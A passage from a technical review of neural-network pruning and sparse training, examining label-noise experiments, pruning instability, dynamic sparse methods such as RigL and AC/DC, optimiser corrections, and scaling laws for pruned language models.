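| 30% | 31.5 | 28.2 | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| 60% | 62.7 | 59.5 | 26.8 | 25.3 |

Jin and colleagues report that pruning improved results by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points, although the error rates in their appendix imply about 37 points at the highest noise level. Gains this large are possible because the correct label is still the most common one. If 60% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the nine other classes, 40% of cat images are still labelled "cat", and each wrong label appears on less than 7% of them. A network can therefore do well by learning the general pattern without fitting the exceptions.

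On the 13 noisy benchmarks, the best pruned network beat the ordinary dense one on 11 and matched it on the other two. Training the dense network for longer did worse than pruning on 9. Narrower dense networks were at most 2.1 points worse than pruned ones. Deleting weights at random beat deleting the smallest ones on 9 of the 13. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having fewer weights, however one removes them.

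Error after pruning also depends on how the surviving weights are treated. On MNIST with 15% wrong labels, pruning gave an error of 10.0% with learning-rate rewinding and 4.4% with weight rewinding, plausibly because resetting the weights erases wrong labels that the dense network had already memorised.

### Which examples pruning affects

Average losses can hide opposite changes in different examples, so Jin and colleagues measured how pruning changed the loss on each training image. They ranked the images by a score from earlier research, which is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the labelled answer early in training, averaged over ten runs. For example, if there are three classes and the label is the first, predictions of 90%, 5% and 5% give a distance of 0.12, while 20%, 70% and 10% give 1.07. Images with high scores tend to cause large changes in the weights,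 so Jin and colleagues call them influential.

They divided the images into 20 groups by score. With the original labels and the best sparsity, the pruned network's training loss was no higher than the dense network's in every group. The change was 3.5 to 71 times as large among the top fifth of images as among the rest. To check that these images matter, they removed the 20% whose loss had improved most and trained dense networks on the rest. On four of the five networks, this raised test error by 0.3 to 0.8 points more than removing a random 20%.

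At 83.22% sparsity, the highest at which it still beat the dense network, ResNet-20 had a higher training loss than the dense network, as did the very sparse VGG-16 mentioned earlier. In both networks, loss rose most in some of the influential groups. Many of the worst-affected images were unusual examples of their class, and some had the wrong label, such as an ImageNet picture of a wild boar labelled as a tusker. Jin and colleagues also trained dense networks on a random sample of the training data plus the worst-affected images. These networks did up to about half a point worse than those trained with the same number of random images added instead.

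Artificial label noise makes it clear which images the network ought to ignore. The loss in these experiments is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label, so it can be converted back into a typical probability. With 15% wrong labels, the dense VGG-16 gave the wrong labels a typical probability of about 94%, so it had memorised them. The best pruned version gave them about 4%, while still giving the unaltered labels about 73%.

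Jin and colleagues tested whether ignoring these images was enough to explain the gain. They removed the images that the pruned network misclassified and trained a dense VGG-16 on the rest, for the same number of steps as before. Its error was 8.8%, 10.1% and 17.8% at the three noise levels, well below the pruned network's. The dense network can therefore find a better solution than the pruned one once the bad labels are gone. Pruning helped identify those labels, but the final network did not need to be sparse.

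On ImageNet with 15% wrong labels, pruning had less to correct because the dense ResNet-50 had not memorised the wrong labels. It gave them a typical probability of about 0.05%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Pruning lowered the error only from 26.4% to 26.2%, and longer dense training lowered it slightly more, to 26.0%.

### The jolt as a source of noise

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the disturbance that deletion causes. They define the instability of a pruning step as the share of test accuracy lost immediately afterwards:

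instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

If pruning lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the network has lost a tenth of its accuracy, so the instability is 10% and the stability is 90%. Most pruning methods are designed to keep stability high by deleting the weights that matter least. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that this might sacrifice some of the benefit of pruning, because disturbing a network during training can regularise it, as dropout does.

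The main experiments used VGG11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten runs for each setting. Pruning deleted whole filters from the last four convolutional layers, removing 42% of VGG11's weights and 46% of ResNet-18's. The settings differed in which filters were deleted (the smallest, the largest or random ones) and how many were deleted at once. Within each architecture, every pruned network ended up the same size, trained for 325 epochs and fitted all its training examples, so neither size nor training time could explain differences in their test accuracy.

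Networks pruned less stably tended to have higher final test accuracy. The correlation between stability and accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet-18, so stability accounts for about 53% of the variation in accuracy between runs for VGG11 and 18% for ResNet-18. Deleting the largest filters, which should do the most damage, often gave the best final network.

This works only up to a point. The next table shows the results when Bartoldson and colleagues deleted a larger total share of ResNet-18's weights. In the original setting, small steps removed up to about 1% of a layer at a time, and large steps up to about 13%.

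| Filters deleted | Steps | Weights deleted in total | Average stability (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Small | 46% | 99.96 | 87.65 |
| Smallest | Large | 46% | 99.47 | 87.72 |
| Largest | Large | 46% | 98.90 | 88.03 |
| Smallest | Small | 59% | 99.94 | 87.52 |
| Smallest | Large | 59% | 98.91 | 87.95 |
| Largest | Large | 59% | 98.14 | 87.48 |

The two best results both have stability of about 98.9%, although one setting deleted the largest filters and the other the smallest. At 98.1% stability, accuracy was lower again. The accuracy differences are only about half a percentage point, and the settings with 59% deleted had only three runs each, so the table is better evidence that a limit exists than of where it is. VGG11 showed a similar limit. Larger steps helped when the deleted filters were small or random, but deleting the largest filters was already so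 disruptive that larger steps made the result worse.

The most direct test of whether the network has to stay smaller was to remove filters only temporarily. Bartoldson and colleagues set VGG11's largest filters to zero, as in pruning, but held them there for only 50 batches, about an eighth of an epoch, before letting them resume training from zero. Final accuracy was very similar to that of permanent pruning. The benefit was again similar when the filters returned with their old values instead.

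Accuracy fell markedly when Bartoldson and colleagues deleted the returned filters again at the end of training, so the network was using them. This rules out the possibility that the filters had stayed idle, which would have left the network smaller in practice. Holding the filters at zero for 1,105 batches was a less clear test, because most of them seem not to have recovered in the first version of the experiment. Adding random Gaussian noise to the weights for the same number of batches also raised accuracy substantially, without setting any weights to zero.

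### Flatness

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed that noise helps by steering the network towards flatter minima. They tested this on VGG11 with several measures, including the sum of the 100 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, how far the weights could move along the most curved directions before the loss rose by 0.1, and how much the gradient varied from one example to another. By every measure, less stable pruning led to a flatter minimum, and flatter minima went with higher test accuracy.

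Bartoldson and colleagues mostly compared different ways of deleting the same number of weights, so we can learn about the sudden disruption from deleting weights from their result, but little about the effect of sparsity itself. Their result is therefore compatible with Paul and colleagues' finding that solutions became sharper as sparsity rose.

The evidence that flatness causes the improvement is weaker. The experiments did not change flatness while holding everything else fixed, so the noise could have affected flatness and accuracy separately. The experiments also measured the curvature of the loss on 512 test images. A network that classifies more of those images confidently and correctly will tend to have a flatter loss on them, so part of the correlation between flatness and accuracy may come from how curvature was measured. Sharpness has other problems as a measure, including its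 dependence on the step size.

### Objections to the noise explanation

Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the paper, doubted that these results would carry over to ordinary training. The main experiments used neither data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) nor a penalty on large weights. One reviewer noted that the networks reached only 85% to 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a standard ResNet-20 with far fewer weights reaches about 91%. Almost any regulariser might help a large network trained without one. The reviewers also objected that Bartoldson and colleagues had chosen the layers and schedules by hand.

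In response, Bartoldson and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 with standard training, removing 10% of the filters from every layer in each block. Less stable pruning still produced better networks than more stable pruning. This satisfied the reviewer who had expected the effect to disappear or reverse, and two reviewers raised their scores.

But on average these pruned networks did not beat the unpruned one. With a gentler schedule, ResNet-18 reached 94.41% after losing 10% of the filters in each layer and 94.25% after losing 6%, against 94.35% for the unpruned network. On CIFAR-100, deleting the largest filters gave 73.41%, against 73.28% without pruning, and removing more than about 15% of the network quickly reduced accuracy. The relation between instability and accuracy may be general, but with the usual regularisation, pruning's advantage is about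 a tenth of a percentage point.

### Dense-sparse-dense training

Dense-sparse-dense training also restores the deleted weights, and Han and colleagues reported much larger gains from it. They suggested that pruning helps the network escape saddle points, which is another version of the idea that the disturbance itself helps. Their dense controls achieved part of the gain, but most of these controls used lower learning rates.

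The size of that difference seems to matter. The table compares the control's learning rate with the rate in the final dense phase of dense-sparse-dense training. The last column shows the share of the total improvement that the control achieved without removing any weights.

| Network and data | Learning rate in the control | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | One hundredth as high | 31% |
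| ResNet-50, ImageNet | One hundredth as high | 38% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | One hundredth as high | 50% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | One tenth as high | 84% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | The same | 78% |

The first three controls were weak because they trained at a hundredth of the learning rate, which barely changes a network's weights. Only the ResNet-20 control used the same schedule throughout. ResNet-20's test error fell from 8.26% to 7.97% with longer dense training and to 7.89% with dense-sparse-dense training. The difference of 0.08 percentage points between the two methods was statistically significant over 16 repetitions, all starting from the same trained network.

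The method also worked on speech recognition, which few of the other experiments have tested. DeepSpeech's word error rate on one test set was 32.2% with dense-sparse-dense training and 33.6% without it. On a second test set the difference was only 0.1 points. Both versions trained for 150 epochs, but dense-sparse-dense training also restarted the learning-rate schedule twice, so the restarts may have produced some of the gain.

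### Training the pruned network from scratch

A pruned network also keeps the trained values of its remaining weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, removed this advantage by giving pruned networks new random weights and then training them. They compared these networks with fine-tuned ones, which continue training from the kept values, usually at a low learning rate. On the CIFAR data sets, they ran each experiment with five random seeds.

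They trained the new networks in two ways. The first used as many epochs as the dense network had. The second used about as much computation as the dense network, which allows more epochs because each one requires less computation in a smaller network. On ImageNet they at most doubled the number of epochs.

For methods that remove whole filters, channels or blocks of layers, training the pruned network from scratch with equal computation nearly always did at least as well as fine-tuning it. After mild pruning of ResNet-34 on ImageNet, for example, fine-tuning gave 72.56% accuracy and training from scratch gave 73.03%, both below the dense network's 73.31%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the pruned network's shape mattered more than its inherited weights.

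Results for deleting single weights were more mixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Weights deleted | Dense | Fine-tuned | From scratch, equal epochs | From scratch, more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 71.70 | 71.85 | 73.12 | 73.77 |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 76.96 | 76.60 | 75.45 | 76.42 |
| DenseNet-BC-100, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 77.59 | 77.41 | 77.65 | 77.80 |
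| VGG-16, ImageNet | 60% | 73.37 | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

The column for equal epochs is the most informative about whether removal helps training, because those networks trained for no longer than the dense ones. Both ImageNet networks lost about two points or more. The main exception is VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, which gained 1.4 points with half its weights removed. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a sparse network can train to a better result than a dense one without extra training, but it comes from one architecture. The DenseNet hardly changed, and the PreResNet got worse.

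VGG-19 also benefited from a mask that came from dense training. Pruning shows which layers of a VGG network have far more weights than they need. When Liu and colleagues used an automatic method to remove 60% of the channels in VGG-16, the fourth layer kept all 128 of its channels, while the eleventh kept about 48 of 512. They designed new networks based only on the average share that survived in each group of layers, and these did as well as the pruned ones. Spreading the deletions evenly over a VGG network was much less efficient. In ResNets and DenseNets, where the surplus is more evenly spread, masks from pruning were often no better than uniform ones.

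Liu and colleagues' conclusion about inherited weights depends on how they fine-tuned. They used the lowest learning rate from the original training and, on ImageNet, fine-tuned for only 20 epochs. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) repeated the comparison for filter pruning on ResNet-34 with 90 epochs and a better learning-rate schedule, and found that fine-tuning beat training from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found in its own tests that fine-tuning generally did better, by a wide margin on ImageNet. Fine-tuning for longer was not enough by itself, since accuracy barely changed when Liu and colleagues went from 40 to 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at the same low learning rate.

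The weights inherited from dense training are probably useful if the learning rate is high enough to adapt them. If so, dense training contributes through the weight values as well as through the choice of which connections to keep.

Across the three architectures and two CIFAR data sets, accuracy varied more between the five seeds at 95% sparsity than in the dense network in five cases out of six, when both were trained for the same number of epochs. For PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation rose from 0.34 to 0.64 percentage points. Five runs are too few to measure the spread precisely, but these results do not support the idea that removing weights makes training more consistent.

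### Reconciling the results

Jin and colleagues attribute the gain on correctly labelled data to longer training, but Bartoldson and colleagues saw gains when every network trained for the same time. Other regularisation probably explains the difference. Jin and colleagues penalised large weights in every network except the one for MNIST, the only network where a pruning method beat longer dense training. Bartoldson and colleagues found clear gains in networks without such a penalty and almost none under standard training. Jolts therefore seem to help mainly when little else limits overfitting.

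Neither explanation requires the weights to stay deleted, because longer dense training never deletes them and the 50-batch experiment restores them. On clean data, most of the gain that researchers have credited to pruning therefore does not depend on permanent removal. The main unexplained exception is VGG-19 on CIFAR-100.

Having fewer weights does help when many labels are wrong, because a dense network that trains for longer still memorises the errors. The benefit depends on the sparsity, and in the pattern called sparse double descent, some levels of pruning make overfitting worse. The benefit also depends on whether the dense network would have memorised the wrong labels, and ResNet-50 did not memorise them on ImageNet.

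Most of this evidence comes from small image networks. The experiments with repeated seeds are largely on MNIST and the CIFAR data sets, whose training sets have at most 60,000 images. Jin and colleagues tested only one network and one level of label noise on ImageNet, and Bartoldson and colleagues did not use ImageNet. In networks trained on far more data per weight, memorising wrong labels may be a smaller problem, and preventing it by pruning would then help less.

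## Large training runs: networks kept sparse during training on images and text

If fewer weights made good solutions easier to find, a network kept sparse for most of its training should perform at least as well as a dense one trained for as long. Researchers have tested this on ImageNet and on language models, where the training data are far more varied than in CIFAR-10. Most of these researchers let the mask change during training, because fixing it at the start usually lowers accuracy.

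### Replacing weights during training

RigL, which Evci, Gale and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the best-known form of dynamic sparse training. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in the following steps.

1. Choose a random mask that deletes 80% of the weights in the layers to be pruned.
2. Train the remaining weights for 100 steps.
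3. Delete the smallest of them. The share deleted starts at 30% and falls as training goes on.
4. Calculate the slope of the loss along every missing weight. Restore as many weights as the last step deleted, choosing those with the steepest slopes and starting them at zero.
5. Return to step 2. After three-quarters of the training, stop changing the mask and train the remaining weights to the end.

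The slope estimates how useful a missing weight would be. If a weight at zero has slope g, one small step of size η lowers the loss by about ηg². With a step size of 0.1, a weight with slope 0.5 would lower the loss by about 0.025, and one with slope 0.05 by only about 0.00025. RigL calculates all these slopes once every 100 steps, so it avoids most of the computation of dense training but still uses information about the whole dense network to choose which weights to add.

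In 2021, Liu, Yin and colleagues proposed that changing the mask helps because the network can try most of the weights a dense network would use at once, while holding only a few at any moment. They called this in-time overparameterisation and measured it by the share of all weights that have been active at least once during training. *SparseOpt* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure.

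For example, suppose a network has 1,000 possible weights and 100 active ones, and each update swaps 30 of these for 30 chosen at random from the 900 inactive ones. After 30 updates, about 67% of all the weights have been active at some point, and after 100 updates about 97% have.

On this account, surplus weights help the search, and a changing mask provides them using less computation. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that a smaller search space is easier to search. Some results from Adnan and colleagues fit this account. They compared RigL with SET, an older method that restores weights at random, on ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity. After 270 epochs on ImageNet, RigL reached 75.26% accuracy and SET 75.17%, so trying new weights seems to matter more here than choosing them well.

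### ResNet-50 and the length of training

The early ImageNet results for dynamic sparse training depended heavily on training length. At 90% sparsity, a ResNet-50 trained with RigL reached 73.0% accuracy in a run of normal length and 76.4% in a run five times as long. The dense network reached 76.8% in a run of normal length. A sparse training step takes about a quarter of the arithmetic of a dense one, so the longer sparse run used somewhat more computation than the dense run and was still slightly less accurate.

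Powerpropagation, which Schwarz, Jayakumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, reached 77.16% at the same sparsity after training for three times the normal length. It writes each weight w as a power of another number v, for instance w = v|v|, and trains v. A step of size η then changes w by about 4η|w| times the slope of the loss with respect to w, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same slope. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, which makes them safer to delete.

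This is 0.36 points above the dense network's 76.8%, but the dense network trained for only a third as long. In the controlled experiments on smaller networks, longer training alone lowered the dense networks' error by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Powerpropagation therefore shows that a ResNet-50 with a tenth of its weights can match an ordinary dense one if it trains for longer, but not that it would be more accurate if both trained for three times the normal length.

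Sparse networks seem to need the extra training time more than dense ones do. Kuznedelev and colleagues argue that sparse networks are undertrained when they train only for as long as suits dense networks, and Adnan and colleagues note that dynamic sparse training can need up to five times as many epochs to generalise as well as dense training. If removing parameters made the loss surface easier to descend, sparse networks should train faster.

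### Alternating dense and sparse phases

AC/DC, which Peste, Iofinova and colleagues introduced in 2021, alternates between training all of a network's weights and training only some of them. After a short dense phase, it removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes and trains the rest with a fixed mask. A few epochs later, it restores the removed weights and trains the whole network again. It repeats this cycle several times and ends with a longer sparse phase.

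Nittala and colleagues studied the role of the dense phases by tracking the weights of a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-100. During sparse phases, many active weights shrank and had small gradients. When the missing weights returned, many were close to zero but had large gradients, so they could grow quickly enough to be included in the next mask. Most weights in the final network had their final sign by the end of the first dense phase. Later sign changes happened mainly in dense phases, which fits Gadhikar and Burkholz's finding that networks need surplus weights to correct their signs.

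Shortening the dense phases from 10 epochs to 3, and lengthening the sparse phases to match, made little difference to accuracy on CIFAR-100. Nittala and colleagues then replaced the dense phases with a method called ARC, which keeps the current mask and temporarily adds the missing weights with the largest slopes. Adding randomly chosen weights instead gave lower accuracy, so the choice of weights matters more here than in the comparison of RigL with SET, perhaps because the mask changes far less often.

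The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 95% sparsity. The RigL and AC/DC figures come from earlier work. Training computation is relative to a dense run and includes only arithmetic on active weights.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| RigL | 69.70 | 0.13 |
| AC/DC | 73.14 | 0.53 |
| ARC, restored weights start at zero | 73.09 | 0.24 |
| ARC, restored weights keep their old values | 72.08 | 0.23 |

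During its expanded phases, ARC trains about 31% of the prunable weights, although the final network keeps only 5% of them. It therefore outperforms RigL with access to many more weights during training. All four results are more than three points below the 76.8% that a dense ResNet-50 reaches in a run of normal length.

Nittala and colleagues also offer a theory of why the alternation works. Their theory covers linear networks with one hidden layer, which learn the strongest pattern in the data first and then weaker ones. Between learning one pattern and the next, training passes close to a saddle point.

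Suppose a network has to multiply one input by 3 and another by 1, using the product of weights a and b for the first and of c and d for the second. Its loss is ½(3 − ab)² + ½(1 − cd)². If all four weights start at 0.01, a and b initially grow three times as fast as c and d. Training soon reaches a point where ab is almost 3, cd is still close to zero and the loss is about 0.5. If pruning then deletes c and d, further training cannot bring the loss below 0.5. If both are restored at 0.1, the loss has a slope of −0.099 with respect to each, so training can learn the second multiplication.

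Restoring both weights at exactly zero would not help in this example, because each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight. The ring-shaped valley in the theory of the loss surface has the same problem. In a real network, a missing weight usually connects neurons that other weights keep active, so its slope can be large even at zero. That may be why starting from zero works well in practice.

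The theorem states that alternating phases can reproduce this sequence of patterns, but it assumes much of what needs explaining, including that the old mask contains little of the direction out of the saddle, that the added weights contain most of it, and that pruning then keeps the weights needed for the new pattern. A second theorem guarantees that a method of this kind converges if, among other conditions, the network keeps many more weights than the best sparse solution uses. The required surplus grows with the square of a ratio measuring how unevenly the loss curves. If that ratio is 10, the network needs at least 100 times as many weights as the solution, multiplied by a constant. In both theorems, therefore, extra weights help training.

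### Optimisers designed for dense networks

Sparse training is hard partly because it uses tools that suit dense networks, such as batch normalisation, which ResNets use to keep signals at a steady scale. Batch normalisation divides each neuron's input signal by the signal's standard deviation over a batch of examples. Removing a share s of a neuron's inputs reduces this standard deviation, so the division magnifies the neuron's gradient. Adnan and colleagues derive a factor of 1/√(1 − s) for independent weights and inputs.

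Consider two neurons that would have equal gradients in a dense network, where one keeps 25% of its inputs and the other keeps 4%. Batch normalisation multiplies the first gradient by 2 and the second by 5. The combined step is therefore larger, and it points 68° from the first neuron's axis instead of 45°. These factors change abruptly whenever the mask changes. SparseOpt cancels them by multiplying each neuron's gradient by √(1 − s), where s is the fraction of its inputs removed, then rescales the whole step to keep its overall size about the same.

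| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 90 epochs | 180 epochs | 270 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RigL, 90% sparsity | 73.88 | 74.99 | 75.26 |
| RigL with SparseOpt, 90% sparsity | 74.41 | 75.06 | 75.26 |
| RigL, 97% sparsity | 69.94 | 72.00 | 72.35 |
| RigL with SparseOpt, 97% sparsity | 71.15 | 72.65 | 72.66 |

The correction mostly makes training faster. At 90% sparsity its benefit disappears by 270 epochs, and at 97% it shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.3. Adnan and colleagues did not train a dense ResNet-50 for the same numbers of epochs, so the table does not show how much of the gap to dense training the correction closes.

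Language models have a different problem, because they usually train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, which makes most steps smaller than the learning rate. A weight that has just returned has no past gradients in its averages, so with Adam's standard settings its first step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.16, times the learning rate, however small its gradient is.

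Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that these oversized steps make the training loss jump after every mask change. They trained a LLaMA-style model with 240 million weights, keeping a quarter of the weights. The jumps disappeared when they deleted weights without restoring any, and were much smaller when restored weights kept their old averages. The jumps therefore come mainly from how the optimiser treats new weights, and a sparse loss surface need not cause them.

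Their method, SMET, restarts Adam's step count for each restored weight, which reduces the size of the weight's first step to the learning rate, and then gradually raises that weight's learning rate from zero. To compensate for these smaller steps and for each neuron having fewer inputs, SMET divides the overall learning rate by the square root of the share of weights kept. Keeping a quarter of the weights therefore doubles the rate. Xiao and colleagues report large improvements over earlier dynamic methods. Their larger models performed only marginally worse at high sparsity than with dense training.

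Adam may also favour solutions that are poorly suited to pruning. Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (*HORST*, 2026) argue that it tends to even out the sizes of the weights, whereas pruning works best when a few are large and the rest are close to zero. Their optimiser adds a second update that multiplies each weight by a factor. If Adam's update would add 0.001 to a weight, the second update raises the weight by about 0.5% at their usual setting. That adds 0.005 to a weight of 1 but only 0.00005 to a weight of 0.01, so large weights move further, as in Powerpropagation.

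HORST raised the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-base, an image classifier built like a language model, from 68.86% to 76.83% when used with AC/DC at 90% sparsity. On DeiT-small at 70% sparsity, it raised accuracy from 71.59% to 78.42%. But Nittala and colleagues reached 75.89% on DeiT-small with AC/DC and the same standard optimiser, also at 70% sparsity and after 300 epochs. Their recipe differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that more than half of HORST's gain on DeiT-small may reflect a weak baseline.

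Jacobs and colleagues did not train a dense DeiT, so these results show that sparse training improved, but not whether it matched dense training. They did train dense GPT-2 models and then pruned them once, without retraining. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose even when they deleted only 10% of the weights in the pruned layers. Deleting half the weights in those layers raised it from 23.46 to 237.17 for the model trained with the standard optimiser, but only from 23.61 to 69.58 for the one trained with HORST.

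### Language models and the average number of weights

Language models usually train on far more data per weight than image networks, so limiting memorisation should help them less. Any benefit they get from pruning during training is therefore more likely to come from better optimisation.

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, studied models that start dense and lose their smallest weights gradually. They began with a standard scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D:

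loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The other letters are positive constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. Jin and colleagues found that the formula also works for pruned models, without a separate term for the final sparsity, if N is the average number of weights over training.

For example, a model with 1 billion weights could stay dense for the first quarter of its training, shrink steadily to 0.5 billion over the next half, and keep that size for the last quarter. Its average size is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75 billion weights. Computation is proportional to this average times the number of training tokens. The table uses constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to dense language models in 2022 (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69), so the differences between rows matter more than the exact losses.

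| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Relative computation | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 200 | 1.00 | 2.325 |
| Pruned from 1 billion to 0.5 billion | 200 | 0.75 | 2.362 |
| Dense, 0.75 billion weights | 200 | 0.75 | 2.362 |
| Dense, 0.5 billion weights | 200 | 0.50 | 2.419 |
| Dense, 0.5 billion weights | 300 | 0.75 | 2.389 |
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 150 | 0.75 | 2.349 |

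The pruned model does better than a dense model of its final size, even if the dense model trains on 50% more text. But it does worse than a model that trains for the same number of steps with all its weights. According to the law, pruning does not lead training to a lower loss than the full network would reach. The pruned model beats the smaller dense model because it had more weights earlier in training.

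In the last row, the 1-billion-weight model uses the same computation as the pruned one but trains on less text, and its predicted loss is slightly lower. With a tenth as much text for both models, the law predicts a slightly lower loss for the pruned model instead. Both differences are within the law's error. Across 30 training runs, its predictions differed from the actual loss by 0.016 on average, and by 0.03 at 60% sparsity, where it fitted worst. A small benefit or harm from sparsity could therefore go unnoticed.

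Jin and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They pruned a model with 138 million weights in its prunable layers to four final sparsities between 20% and 80%. For each sparse model, they trained a dense model of the same size as the sparse model's average during training, using the same amount of text. Each pair reached a similar final loss. At 80% sparsity, the sparse model averaged about 40% of its starting size and finished at 20%, so it ended up half the size of a dense model that performed about as well.

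They justify using the average by arguing that, after the early stages, each step lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the number of active weights. A weight then contributes about as much early in training as late. This holds only for sensible pruning schedules, because pruning immediately or waiting until halfway through usually gave a higher loss than starting after a quarter of the computation. The savings in computation are also theoretical, because the experiments masked weights without skipping their arithmetic. At 80% sparsity, the real computation could be up to five times the amount counted.

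The law concerns models that begin dense, but the GPT-2 experiments of Nittala and colleagues include one that is sparse from the start. All their sparse models trained for 600,000 steps. RigL ended with a perplexity of 23.07, AC/DC with 23.03 and ARC with 21.25. An outside run of the same training code without pruning reached about 17.3. That run was not a matched control, but the gap is large, especially since the sparse models kept their token embeddings dense, so deleting 80% of the weights in the other layers removed only about 55% of the whole model.

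Some researchers make stronger claims for brain-inspired methods. One such method, Cannistraci-Hebb training, chooses which connections to restore from the pattern of existing connections, without using the slope of the loss. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues report that networks trained with a version of it beat dense networks on image classification with 1% of the connections, on translation with 5%, and on zero-shot language tests with 30%. In a zero-shot test, a model does a task without having been trained on examples of it.

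The image result concerns fully connected networks, which are a weak baseline for images because they ignore which pixels are adjacent. Sparsity may help these networks by removing unnecessary connections. The translation result is more relevant to the claim that sparse training can beat dense training, provided the dense models were tuned as carefully as the sparse ones.

Zero-shot scores are poor evidence at this scale. One of Nittala and colleagues' sparse GPT-2 models scored 23.55% on a set of science questions, compared with 22.10% for OpenAI's dense GPT-2. Most of the questions had four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25%. On another test, with two possible answers, the sparse model scored 52.64% and the dense model 51.85%. Scores this close to chance do not show that the sparse model is better. Average loss on a large body of unseen text is a more sensitive measure.

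### Equal steps, equal size and equal computation

Whether sparse training keeps up with dense training depends on what the comparison holds equal. Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *BARTER*, report results for all three kinds of comparison, using small image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models. BARTER removes whole units, so the network is actually smaller during training. From time to time it deletes the least useful unit in one layer and copies a useful one in another, dividing the original's output weights between the original and the copy. The copying is nearly the same as the splitting step that turned poor minima into saddles in the theory of two-layer networks.

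The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs. The fixed network starts with the same units as BARTER but never moves any. The dense network reached 73.49%.

| Share of weights kept in the pruned layers | Fixed network (%) | BARTER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.16 | 66.13 |
| 30% | 70.43 | 71.38 |
| 50% | 71.80 | 72.85 |
| 70% | 72.99 | 73.26 |

When trained for the same number of steps, the sparse networks do worse than the dense one, although the gap at 70% is within the variation between runs. Sui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adapted a pretrained model to CIFAR-100. RigL with 70% of the weights reached 72.31% accuracy, effectively the same as the dense network's 72.23%. At high sparsity, dense training also did better in the ResNet-50 and GPT-2 experiments when the number of steps was equal.

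Sparse training does best when compared with training a network of the same final size. BARTER beat the fixed network at every size, by 0.3 to 3.0 points, and the scaling law predicts that a gradually pruned language model will beat one that was small throughout. In both cases the better network had more options during training than it kept at the end, because BARTER could choose where to put its units and the pruned language model began with more weights.

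Results are mixed when sparse and dense training use similar amounts of computation. Gradually pruned language models match dense ones of the same average size, but RigL's long ImageNet run used somewhat more computation than dense training and was still slightly less accurate. Counting only active weights also makes most sparse methods look more efficient than they are. On the graphics processor that Sui and colleagues used, the dense network took 68.5 seconds per epoch and BARTER took 11.9, but RigL with 10% of the weights took 69.0 because the hardware still processed the zeros.

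Sui and colleagues used the computation BARTER saved to train for longer when they adapted the pretrained model. With 30% of the weights and 324 epochs, the model reached 70.39%, compared with 72.23% for the dense network after 100 epochs. With 10% of the weights and 906 epochs, it reached 65.65%, 6.6 points below the dense network.

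## Measurements of sharpness, barriers and paths in pruned networks

Sparse networks often need several times as many epochs as dense ones. The optimiser and the learning-rate schedule may be the cause, or the loss surface may be harder to descend. Some researchers have examined the surface directly by estimating how sharply it curves where training ends and by checking whether the loss rises along lines and curves between trained networks.

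### Estimating sharpness

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but the Hessian of a large network is too big to store. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 600 trillion entries. Power iteration avoids storing it by multiplying the Hessian by one vector at a time, which requires only gradients. To multiply it by a vector v, one can calculate the gradient at the trained weights and again after moving the weights a tiny distance ε along v, then divide the difference by ε.

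The method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most in the direction of greatest curvature, so the vector turns towards that direction. The curvature along the vector is the estimate of the greatest curvature. Suppose the curvatures are 10 and 1 and the vector starts halfway between the two directions. The estimate is 5.5 at first, 9.91 after one multiplication and 9.999 after two. If the smaller curvature is 9 instead of 1, the vector turns much more slowly, but the estimate still reaches 9.99 after 20 multiplications.

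Anyone measuring the sharpness of a pruned network must also decide whether to include the deleted weights in the Hessian. By the interlacing theorem, leaving them out cannot raise the sharpness at a given point, and it may lower it a lot. Suppose the loss of a 100-weight network curves in only one direction, which involves all the weights equally, and the curvature is 10. Leaving 95 of the weights out of the Hessian reduces the measured sharpness to 0.5, although the network and the loss surface haven't changed.

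### Why sharpness can mislead

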